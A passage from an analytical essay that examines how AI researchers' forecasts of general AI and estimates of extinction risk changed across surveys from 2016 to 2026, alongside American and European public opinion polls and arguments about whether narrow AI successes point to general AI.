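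Zhang and colleagues combined the curves differently, by taking the median of each of the two numbers that define a curve's shape. Their method gives 2058 instead of 2061 for the 2016 answers, so a difference of a year or two between surveys means very little.

### Six years with almost no change

Researchers answered the 2016 survey about two months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, and their forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2061. In the 2022 survey, conducted after the release of GPT-3, the forecast date was 2060.

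The 2019 forecast also appears unchanged, but Zhang and colleagues had asked about an easier goal. Machines that can do over 90% of economically relevant tasks should arrive sooner than machines that can do every task. If researchers gave the same date for both, they may have become slightly more cautious since 2016.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to find out whether individuals had changed their minds. They wrote to all 352 people who had answered in 2016, repeated the original question, and matched 49 of them to their earlier answers. The group's forecast had moved from 2062 to 2076. With so few people, the change could easily be due to chance, and statistical tests could not rule that out. Still, this is the only comparison in the table that follows the same people, and it gives no sign that they had come to expect an earlier date.

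From 2016 on, researchers' forecast date for general AI stayed the same despite repeated successes at narrow tasks. This does not fit well with the simple account that such successes convinced researchers that general AI was near. The ImageNet results changed how vision researchers worked, but no survey shows that they brought forecasts for general AI forward. An earlier shift could have gone unrecorded, because nobody asked the same question of the same kind of people before 2012.

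Most AI researchers surveyed thought progress in their own areas was speeding up. Grace and colleagues asked each researcher whether progress in their area had been faster in the first or the second half of their time working on it. In 2016, 67% chose the second half and only 10% the first. In 2022, 56% chose the second half, and in 2023, 60% did. So by 2016 most researchers no longer thought of their own area as stagnant, but they still placed high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 45 years away.

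Attitudes to safety changed more in this period than forecasts did. The share of researchers who thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. Nearly all of this increase came before ChatGPT's release. The trend looks real, since Grace and colleagues defined safety research the same way each time, as work aimed mainly at reducing AI's risks rather than making systems more capable.

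### Thirteen years in fourteen months

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and hundreds of researchers signed public warnings about AI. The year by which researchers expected a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved from 2060 in the first survey to 2047 in the second.

Grace and colleagues added four publication venues to the original two in 2023, but this change in the sample does not explain the earlier dates. Of the 2023 respondents, 58% had published at the original conferences, and their opinions were very similar to everyone else's. The question's wording had not changed, and the difference is far too large to be chance (p = 0.0001 among respondents who received the question in the format that the team tested). So researchers of this kind did give earlier dates in 2023 than in 2022, although no one has shown that particular individuals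 changed their minds.

Forecasts for specific tasks, such as folding laundry or building a website that takes payments, moved much less. Of 32 tasks in both surveys, researchers expected 21 sooner than before and 11 later, and the average date moved by one year. The shift was smaller partly because a task that people expect in six years cannot come 13 years sooner. But that does not explain why researchers expected 11 tasks later, or why they now expected 15 of the 18 tasks on the 2016 list later than they had in 2016. Researchers were not simply combining their forecasts for individual tasks to get an overall forecast.

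### The 69-year gap

Answers to a second question from Grace and colleagues make the 2047 date for HLMI look much less reliable. The question asked about full automation of labour (FAOL), the point when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people. The 774 researchers who answered it in 2023 gave a 50% chance of reaching that point by 2116, 69 years after the HLMI date.

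The two answers are very hard to reconcile. A surgeon's job consists of tasks, such as reading scans, making incisions and talking to relatives. Once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every part of the surgeon's job, and of every other job. So FAOL should arrive by the time HLMI does, or shortly afterwards. Both questions also include an instruction to consider feasibility rather than adoption, so delays by hospitals or regulators can't explain the gap.

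Grace and colleagues write that they do not know the explanation. They point out that only the HLMI question told people to assume no major disruption to science. The researchers who answered the FAOL question had also just estimated when four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, shop salesperson and AI researcher) would be automated, and had named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about specific jobs such as surgery may well lead people to give later dates than thinking about "tasks" in the abstract.

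Other changes that should not matter also affected the answers. Half of the respondents named the year in which the chance of HLMI would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, while the other half gave the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 50 years. The first format gave a 50% chance of HLMI in 17 years, and the second in 34. Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how far their own area had progressed towards human level since they joined it, and projected that rate forwards. This gave a median of 19 years, compared with 24 for the direct question about HLMI and 93 for FAOL.

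So 2047 is an unreliable estimate of when AI researchers expect machines to overtake people. A slightly different question could have produced 2040, 2057 or 2116. The change between surveys is more trustworthy than the date because researchers answered the same question both times. If the wording skewed their answers by a similar amount in each survey, the change would still be roughly right.

This only works if the error stays roughly constant, and the FAOL answers suggest that it varies. The forecast date for FAOL went from 2136 in the 2016 survey to 2164 in 2022, then to 2116 in 2023. The HLMI date hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, so the 28-year delay in FAOL was probably mostly noise. The change after 2022 is better supported because both dates moved earlier. Even the 2023 answer format that produced the longer wait for HLMI gave 34 years, compared with the 2022 survey's combined figure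 of 37.

Differences between groups of researchers also make it harder to compare surveys over time. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, respondents with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI considerably sooner than those with one from North America. Zhang and colleagues found the same in 2019, when the Asian-educated group's timelines were about half as long. If one survey reaches a larger share of people educated in Asia than the last, the average date can move even if no one has changed their mind.

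There is also no way to check how well researchers predict general AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, points out that experts have no track record in this particular area. It adds that surveys may contain too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential, since they are more likely to have chosen a career in it.

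### How many researchers expect a catastrophe?

Nearly everyone in the 2023 survey answered a question about HLMI's long-run effect on humanity. They assumed that it would exist one day and divided 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each person then received one of three questions about extinction. The share who gave at least a 10% chance depended on the wording:

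- 38% for an "extremely bad" outcome, assuming that HLMI exists
- 41% for AI causing human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, within 100 years
- 47% for the same outcome with no time limit
- 51% for people's inability to control advanced AI causing that outcome

The last two figures are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause cannot be more likely than extinction from AI overall. Different people answered the two questions and the gap is small, so chance may partly explain it. But naming a cause can also make a disaster easier to imagine, which makes it seem more likely.

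Researchers also disagreed widely. On the question with no time limit, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that the middle 90% of the 1,321 answers ranged from 0% to 70%. The mean was 16.2%, compared with a median of 5%, because a minority gave very high figures.

These estimates did not rise when the forecast dates moved earlier. The median chance of an "extremely bad" outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and the share of researchers who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023. The most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave a mean of 8% in 2013, and the mean in the 2023 survey was 9%. The samples differ, but the results give little evidence of growing fear of extinction.

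Researchers' views of the danger may still have changed. The question was about the long run and assumed that HLMI would exist, so a researcher who now expected it in 2047 rather than 2060 had no reason to change their answer. They could think the danger was just as likely as before but much closer, as Hinton did.

### Dietterich's objection

Thomas Dietterich, a former AAAI president who called in 2015 for continued study of loss of control, declined to take the 2023 survey after reading the questions. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that asking researchers for the probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens human existence. He also disliked being told to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist, which not every researcher accepts.

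Katja Grace replied to critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025. She wrote that everyone who completed the survey had considered extinction-like outcomes in two ways, and that the four wordings gave similar results, with medians of 5% for three and 10% for the fourth. She thinks this shows that the result does not depend on one badly chosen question.

Her reply deals well with the complaint about assuming HLMI. The only one of the four questions that required this assumption produced the lowest share of worried answers, so the assumption does not seem to have inflated the result. Her reply is weaker on Dietterich's main complaint. All four questions mention extinction, so they may all bias answers in the same direction, and agreement between them would not reveal that bias.

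Grace and colleagues themselves cite a study by Ezra Karger and others that shows how large such effects can be. Members of the public estimated AI's existential risk in different formats, and their answers differed by a factor of nearly a million. People who first saw examples of very unlikely events gave much lower figures. AI researchers are more used to numbers, so the effect on them may be smaller. Researchers who had thought more about AI's risks also gave higher estimates, whereas one would expect lower ones if the answers came only from unfamiliarity with small probabilities.

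Dietterich's refusal also illustrates response bias, which distorts results when the people who answer a survey differ from those who don't. In 2023, 85% of the researchers contacted did not take part. To avoid attracting mainly people with strong views, Grace and colleagues paid participants and sent invitations that revealed little about the subject. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought extensively about the social impacts of smarter-than-human AI, so enthusiasts did not dominate the sample. The team looked for signs of bias and found none that would change the results much.

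It is possible to work out roughly how much a hidden bias would matter. Suppose that the researchers who didn't answer were only half as likely as the others to give an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 10% chance, so 19% of them instead of 38%. The share among everyone contacted would then be

0.15 × 38% + 0.85 × 19% ≈ 22%

That is much lower than the published figure, but it would still be more than one researcher in five.

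Choosing a different kind of sample has a bigger effect. Before a public event at Harvard about AI and existential risk, the organisers asked the audience a slightly altered version of the extinction question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers. People who attend an event about a danger are likely to take it seriously already. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts chosen for their knowledge of AI's harms. That makes sense for ranking the harms, but their answers cannot be treated as those of AI researchers in general.

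### Why only 3% named existential risk

In mid-2024 a team at University College London (UCL) surveyed AI researchers in more than 90 countries and received 4,260 responses. The team asked an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and sorted the answers by hand. Only 3% named existential risk. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (Karanam) reports the team's view that the survey suggests they are not.

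This result and the AI Impacts result can both be true, though they seem to contradict each other. In a hypothetical group of 100 researchers, suppose 40 think there is at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. If 37 of those 40 worry more about disinformation, because they can already see it happening, only 3% of the group names such an outcome as the greatest worry.

Many researchers in the 2023 survey do seem to think like this. Grace and colleagues asked how much concern 11 possible problems deserved over the next thirty years. False information ranked first, with 86% of respondents calling it a "substantial" or "extreme" concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals ranked seventh, below inequality and biased decisions. Separately, 55% of those asked said that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings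 of AI research.

Karanam's subtitle therefore goes too far. A person who names disinformation as their greatest worry may rank extinction second or may think it is nonsense. The AI Impacts figures can mislead in the opposite direction, because a researcher can enter "10%" just because the question requires a number, and then never think about it again. The UCL question is better for learning what researchers are thinking about, while the AI Impacts questions are better for learning whether they rule out a catastrophe, which most of them do not.

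### Surveys since 2024

In a survey of 475 respondents that AAAI published in 2025, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce general AI. In the UCL survey, 51% agreed that AI research leads inevitably to general AI and 24% disagreed, according to Tech Brew (2025). Someone who expects general AI to need a new idea can hold both majority opinions, and can also expect that idea to arrive before 2047. The AAAI figure comes from a single survey, so it does not measure whether doubts are growing or shrinking, and its respondents had not seen the systems of 2026.

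The Forecasting Research Institute uses a better design for detecting trends. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a panel of experts who answer new questions every month, so the panel's later answers can be compared with its earlier ones. The panel includes economists and technologists as well as computer scientists, so its results are not directly comparable with surveys of AI authors. The institute puts the same questions to the public and to superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting contests.

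In April and May 2026 the panel forecast AI progress on a measure devised by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR times how long human experts need for various software tasks, then finds the length of task that an AI model completes 80% of the time. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best model could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours at that rate. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and gave a 50% chance of reaching eight hours by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Superforecasters expected eight hours by 2028 and the public by 2037.

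The experts' two answers imply that they expected progress to slow. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months means doubling about every seven months. At that rate, models would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027, not 2030. Experts may have had reasons to expect a slowdown, but they had recently underestimated progress. In an earlier round, the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of very hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Based on results published after that round closed, the institute wrote in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

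The panel also had trouble predicting government restrictions on AI. In a round that closed shortly before 12 June 2026, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, and a 25% chance by 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models on 12 June. This export control was not quite the kind of restriction the question described, but it came much sooner than most of the panel had expected anything similar.

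Some disagreements in that round were about definitions. The experts estimated how much of the total risk of catastrophe involves AI. Those who gave a large share thought AI would soon be part of everything and could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it, while those who gave a small share regarded the other causes as separate dangers. Two experts could therefore expect the same future and report very different risks from AI.

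### Slower or faster?

Researchers' opinions on the speed of AI development may have changed more recently. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked researchers which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Of those who answered, 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 39% faster progress. In the UCL survey a year later, about 40% of researchers disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, and 29% agreed.

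Researchers may also have come to see an intelligence explosion as less remote. In all three AI Impacts surveys, the median researcher gave about even odds to the argument that if AI did nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer 2026) describes the idea of AI systems designing better ones as abstract and futuristic "until recently".

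In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. The figure in 2023 was 35%. Differences in sample or wording could account for much of this apparent rise, and Sandle's summary gives neither. Someone content with today's speed might still choose "slow down" if the alternative were to accelerate, and a survey about catastrophic risk may attract people who already worry about it. To establish a trend, someone would have to ask the same kind of researchers the 2023 question again.

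## How did public attitudes change?

The American public's attitude to AI changed at about the same time as researchers' forecasts. In December 2022, 38% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. By summer 2023 the figure was 52%, and it has hardly moved since. But American pollsters only began to repeat questions like this around 2020. The best record of public attitudes in the earlier years, when neural networks learned to recognise photographs and play Go, is newspaper coverage.

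### Thirty years of the *New York Times*

For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Fast and Horvitz collected the more than 3 million articles that the *New York Times* published between January 1986 and May 2016. They kept the little over 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", and had three people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, read each one.

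The workers rated how closely the paragraph concerned AI and how optimistic or pessimistic it was about AI's future. They also ticked any items that applied from a list of eight hopes and seven concerns, such as better healthcare or loss of control. Fast and Horvitz averaged the ratings, but they had to decide how many of the three workers must tick a concern for it to count. They checked the options against their own reading of paragraphs about military uses of AI:

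| Workers who must tick the concern | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 59% |
| 3 | 100% | 18% |

Precision is the share of tagged paragraphs that express the concern, and recall is the share of paragraphs expressing the concern that receive the tag. Fast and Horvitz counted a single vote as enough to tag a paragraph, because requiring more would have missed four in ten genuine cases and some concerns were already rare. Loss of control, for example, came up only 231 times in thirty years.

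The 100% recall figure may be too high, because Fast and Horvitz checked only paragraphs that at least one worker had ticked and so could not count mentions that all three had missed. If the precision for loss of control was also 81%, about 44 of the 231 mentions were mistakes. Such mistakes probably did not create a false trend. For example, if the true share of AI articles that mention loss of control rises from 1% to 4%, and mistakes add one percentage point to each year's share, the measured share rises from 2% to 5%, so a fourfold increase looks like a 2.5-fold one.

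AI's share of the newspaper's articles fell as the slump of the late 1980s began, reached its lowest point in 1995 and rose sharply from late 2009. Fast and Horvitz say the cause of the rise is unclear, but note that it followed the revival of neural networks and the newspaper's own front-page story about Horvitz's panel. Watson's victory and AlexNet cannot have started the rise, because they came more than a year later.

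Throughout the thirty years, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one, and both kinds multiplied after 2009. The specific worries changed much more. Complaints that AI was making too little progress peaked in 1988, and many of the later articles tagged with this complaint were looking back at old disappointments. The share of AI articles that raised fears of losing control of AI more than tripled compared with the 1980s. Articles saying that AI would make work easier became less common, while articles about lost jobs increased sharply. Hopes for AI in healthcare and education also grew. The newspaper linked AI with space weapons in the late 1980s, chess in the late 1990s, and "driverless vehicles" and "doomsday" after 2010.

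So fear of losing control of AI was already growing in the newspaper's coverage while every system it reported on was narrow. Fast and Horvitz take this as a sign that more of the public believed people might soon be able to build dangerous AI.

That conclusion is doubtful, because an article can mention a danger without anyone believing in it. One of the paper's examples of concern about loss of control is the 2009 story about Horvitz's panel, whose members mostly thought it was unlikely. The paper's definition also covers scenarios like those in the *Terminator* films and *Ex Machina*, so a film review could count. And a few remarks by Elon Musk or Stephen Hawking can lead to many articles without changing many readers' minds.

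Fast and Horvitz tested whether the trend held outside the newspaper. They trained a simple statistical model to predict from a paragraph's words whether it was about losing control of AI, then ran it on every Reddit post from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned "artificial intelligence". They checked 100 of the posts by hand and measured a precision of 80%. The concern rose on Reddit much as it had in the *Times*, which is good evidence that people other than journalists were talking about it. But Reddit's users are not typical of the public, and they often discuss what they have just read in the news.

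### Zhang and Dafoe's survey of 2018

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran one of the first detailed polls of Americans about AI in June 2018, for the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford. The polling company YouGov put their questions to 2,000 adults. After reading a short explanation of AI, 41% supported developing it and 22% opposed it, a ratio close to that of optimistic to pessimistic articles in the *Times*. But 82% wanted robots and AI to be "carefully managed".

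People were less keen on more advanced systems. The Center for the Governance of AI's *High-level machine intelligence* reports their views on machines that could do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person. This is an easier standard than the "every task" used in the AI Impacts surveys. Only 31% supported building such machines, and 27% were opposed. When Zhang and Dafoe asked about the long-run effect on humanity, 34% expected it to be bad and 26% good. The 34% included the 12% who chose "extremely bad", an answer that mentioned possible human extinction.

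The public also expected these machines much sooner than AI researchers did. Zhang and Dafoe combined the public's answers with the method used for researchers and got a 50% chance by 2026, compared with 2061 for the researchers surveyed in 2016. The surveys defined the machines differently, which might explain some of the gap, but Zhang and Dafoe doubted that it explained much, since a pilot survey with another definition had also produced early dates.

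However, the public's date may reflect uncertainty more than expectation. The median respondent gave a 54% chance within ten years, and many people say "fifty-fifty" when they have no idea. If everyone had done that, the calculation would have given a date of 2028 even though nobody had a real forecast. How people picture AI may also matter. *Public Opinion Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, 2021), a review of surveys from around the world, found that the public tends to think of AI as human-like, while AI researchers do not.

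### Concern since 2021

Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked people every year since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives the full series of results.

| Year | More excited, all adults | More concerned, all adults | More concerned, ages 18–29 | More concerned, ages 50–64 |
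|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18% | 37% | 31% | 41% |
| 2022 | 15% | 38% | 29% | 43% |
| 2023 | 10% | 52% | 42% | 59% |
| 2024 | 11% | 51% | 39% | 56% |
| 2025 | 10% | 50% | 47% | 52% |
| 2026 | 9% | 52% | 55% | 47% |

Chance alone produces small differences between polls. For a random sample of *n* people of whom a share *p* give some answer, the margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Pew surveyed 3,488 people in June 2026, with a margin of error of 1.7 percentage points, or slightly more after weighting the sample to match the population. The changes among all adults since 2023 are small enough to be chance, but the 14-point rise in concern between 2022 and 2023 is far too large for that. Concern rose by 13 to 16 points in every age group that year.

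The total has been steady since then, but concern has moved in opposite directions in two age groups. Since 2023 it has risen by 13 points among adults under 30, who used to be the least worried group, and fallen by 12 points among people aged 50 to 64. McClain and Park emphasise the young, and the fall in the older group has attracted less attention.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) shows the same trend among the young but a different one among adults overall. The share of adults who said AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Among those under 30, it rose from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026. Gallup and Pew may differ because Gallup asked about AI's effect on society and Pew about feelings. In 2026, 52% of Gallup's respondents said AI's good and bad effects balance, a view people can hold while still feeling uneasy about AI. In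 both series, though, the public as a whole was about as negative in 2026 as in 2023.

Opinion of AI worsened between 2025 and 2026 on some measures. In March 2026, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac University's pollsters that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year, according to Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Research!America, a group that campaigns for medical research, asked people to choose between a statement about AI's potential to improve their lives and one about its risks. Its *As AI Becomes Mainstream, Public Opinion Shifts* (2026) reports that the share choosing the first fell from about 52% to 43%, while the share choosing the second rose from about 33% to 49%. The article dates the earliest of these polls to 2020, but a note on one of its charts says August 2023, so it is unclear how long the change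 took.

The share of Americans confident that AI would act in the public interest was 46% in both late 2024 and August 2026. Over that period, it fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans, according to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026). Both groups had seen the same improvements in AI, so the improvements alone can't explain why their opinions moved in opposite directions.

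### Jobs

Concern about AI covers several fears, and the evidence of a recent increase is strongest for fear of job losses, because three pollsters repeated their own questions and all found a rise. McClain and Park report that 71% of adults expect AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Among those under 30, the figure rose from 61% to 73%. Gallup asked about the next ten years and found a rise from 73% in 2025 to 79% in 2026. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) recorded the largest change, from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026.

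People expect these losses even though they are not especially impressed by AI. In 2023 and 2026, Gallup asked Americans whether AI does various tasks better or worse than people, including driving a car and giving medical or financial advice. The share who said "worse" fell by five to seven percentage points for those three tasks, but Americans still think people do better on every task in the comparison. These views can be consistent, since an employer may prefer a machine that does a job slightly worse for much less money.

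### Misuse

Americans worry more about people using AI to harm humanity than about autonomous AI agents doing so. When asked to choose in September 2026, 52% were more concerned about people and 33% about autonomous agents, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

People already had this preference in 2018, when Zhang and Dafoe asked about 13 problems that governments and companies might have to manage. People rated surveillance, fake content online, cyberattacks and data privacy highest for likelihood and importance. Privacy was still a leading worry in April 2026, when 63% of voters in a Fox News poll thought that AI hurt privacy and 13% thought that it helped (Balara, 2026). The same voters were almost evenly split on whether AI hurt (30%) or helped (26%) their own lives. AI researchers had similar priorities in 2023.

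### Pace

In late September 2026 the AP-NORC Center, run by the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States and 8% too slowly. Democrats (76%) were more likely than Republicans (54%) to say "too quickly". Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted the government to protect workers.

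Two other pollsters had asked about the pace of AI earlier in the year. *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (RealClearPolling, 2026) reports that 59% of voters in a January Fox News poll thought AI was moving too quickly. In May YouGov (2026) put the figure at 71%. The three organisations recruit people differently and use different wording, and none of the results comes with an earlier answer to the same question, so the differences between them are not good evidence of a rise followed by a fall.

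Wording matters even more when pollsters ask what should be done. In autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause in developing advanced AI until it is proven safe. A year later, Quinnipiac offered four options. Only 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% chose to slow down. The institute campaigns for a pause, so it has an interest in a high figure, but the answer options alone could explain much of the difference, because someone who wants slower development may well support a pause if no milder option is offered. A mid-September poll reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

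### Extinction

Most Americans in the CBS News poll worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Quinnipiac found that 38% of adults were very concerned, and 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI could threaten human survival. In 2018, only 12% of respondents had chosen the answer that mentioned extinction.

These figures do not show that fear of extinction has become six times as common, because Zhang and Dafoe asked people which outcome they expected, while Quinnipiac asked whether they were concerned about a possibility. Someone who thinks there is a 2% chance of human extinction could reasonably be very concerned about it without expecting it. Quinnipiac and CBS News also polled people within weeks of Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown, which warned about runaway AI agents, so the attitudes they recorded may not last.

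*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters from before that summer. In the survey, 27% said that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. 25% of all voters thought extinction likely and did not name AI, while about 2% did both. Roughly 7% of the voters who thought extinction likely therefore named AI as a top issue, close to the 6% among all voters.

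Jain's title says that these people don't care, but there are other explanations. Some may have said "likely" without thinking much about it. Others may believe it and see no point in voting on it. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also brought up *The Terminator* and said of AI's future, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

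### Outside the United States

The European Commission's Eurobarometer survey covers some of the years American polls missed. It asked people across the European Union for their general view of robots, and the share with a positive view fell from 70% in 2012 to 64% in 2014. In 2017 it was 61%, although by then the question covered robots and artificial intelligence together. Europeans therefore became slightly less favourable between AlexNet and the aftermath of AlphaGo, but the change was gradual, unlike the American jump of 2023. Like Americans in 2018, a large majority of Europeans also wanted these technologies to be managed carefully.

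More recent comparisons suggest that Americans are unusually worried. In spring 2025, Pew asked its question about concern and excitement in 25 countries. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited, compared with about half in the United States and Italy. South Korea had the lowest figure, at 16%. South Koreans had seen a machine defeat their national champion, Lee Sedol, so such a defeat does not necessarily make people afraid of AI. Zhang's 2021 review had already found that people in East Asia trusted AI more than people elsewhere did.

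### Experts and the public

McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) asked AI experts and the public the same questions in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 adults in August 2024 and ran a separate survey of experts.

| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
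| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| AI will benefit me personally | 76% | 24% |
| More excited than concerned | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |

Experts and the public could both be right about whether AI will benefit them personally, because people who work in AI are likely to do well if it succeeds, while some of the public may lose their jobs. Their disagreement about the country as a whole is harder to explain this way, because both groups were judging the same future. Experts know more about what AI can do, but optimists are also more likely to have become experts, and knowing how a network works does not help much in predicting who will profit from it. Despite these differences, McClain and colleagues found that both groups wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives and worried that the government would regulate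 it too little.

The disagreement seems to be mainly about the ordinary effects of AI. In 2018 Zhang and Dafoe compared the public with AI researchers on the long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence. They scored the five outcomes from −2 for "extremely bad" to +2 for "extremely good". The public had picked one outcome each, but the researchers had given a probability *p* to every outcome, so Zhang and Dafoe worked out each researcher's expected score:

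score = Σₖ pₖvₖ

where vₖ is the value of outcome *k*. The researchers averaged 0.08 and the public −0.17. Both are close to neutral, and the gap between them is only a quarter of one step on the scale. The surveys were six years apart and asked different things, but they suggest that the public differs from experts less over superintelligent machines than over AI at work and in daily life.

The public's greater worry does not seem to come from expecting faster progress. In 2018, Americans expected advanced AI much sooner than researchers did, but in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the public expected slower progress on software tasks than the experts did.

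## Does success at narrow tasks justify expecting general AI?

Surveys record what people expect from AI, but mostly leave out their reasons. Someone who expects general AI because narrow systems have improved so much, and fears it, usually relies on four premises:

1. The narrow successes came from general learning methods, which suit many tasks.
2. Those methods keep improving as engineers add computing power and data.
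3. Enough improvement will produce broad competence.
4. Broad competence will be dangerous.

If each of the four premises has an 80% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are true, the chance that all four are true is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. The total chance of dangerous AI could be higher, since general AI might also come from a method nobody has invented yet.

### General methods

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, defended the first two premises in a 2019 essay called "The Bitter Lesson". He found the same sequence of events in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their own understanding of a task into a program, which helped for a while and then stopped helping. Others then overtook them using search or learning, general methods that could use far more computing power. The lesson was bitter because the researchers' hard-won knowledge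 had mattered so little.

Sutton uses Deep Blue as an example because it relied on massive search, but it fits his lesson imperfectly, since IBM's engineers had also put in a lot of chess knowledge by hand. Later systems fit better. In 2017 DeepMind used a single algorithm, AlphaZero, to learn Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone. Engineers still make choices that suit the task, such as the convolutional layers in AlexNet, but these contribute little compared with what the network learns. So the first premise is true of most famous results since 2012, though not of Watson.

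The premise is about methods, however, and a general method can produce many narrow systems. AlphaZero used one method to learn three games, but the network that played Go could not play chess.

### Computing power and data

The best evidence for the second premise comes from language models. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how a model's loss, which is its average error in predicting the next piece of text, falls as the computing power *C* used in training grows. Over a range of more than seven factors of ten, they found roughly

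loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times as much computing power therefore cuts the loss by about 11%, since 10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89. The trend is very regular, but if it continued, halving the loss would take about a million times as much computing power. In 2024 Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán estimated that the computing power used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. At fourfold growth, a millionfold increase takes ten years.

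Nobody can be sure that exponential growth will last. In a 2017 essay for MIT Technology Review, *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks called it a mistake to assume that it will, and gave Apple's iPod as an example. The storage on a $400 iPod doubled about once a year and reached 160 gigabytes in 2007. Ten more doublings would have given 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but the iPhone with the most storage that year had 256, because people had no use for more. AI developers do have a use for more computing power, but they could run short of money, electricity or training text.

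The loss is also a poor guide to which abilities will appear, or when. A small, steady fall in loss can accompany a sudden jump in scores on a particular test. The second premise has held so far, and anyone who denied it in 2012 or 2020 would have been wrong. It supports a forecast that models will improve, but not a forecast of what they will be able to do.

### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who criticised AI for about half a century, thought the third premise did not follow from early successes. He called the mistake the "first-step fallacy", a term from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. People who make it imagine a continuous path to general AI and count every improvement as a step along it. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) repeats a comparison by Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, who said this reasoning was like claiming that the first monkey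 to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

The monkey can find taller trees, but no tree reaches the moon. To know whether a success is a step towards general AI, one would need to know whether the method behind it has a similar limit. Bayes' rule gives a way to think about this. Let H be the hypothesis that a line of research leads to general AI, and E some success along the way. Then

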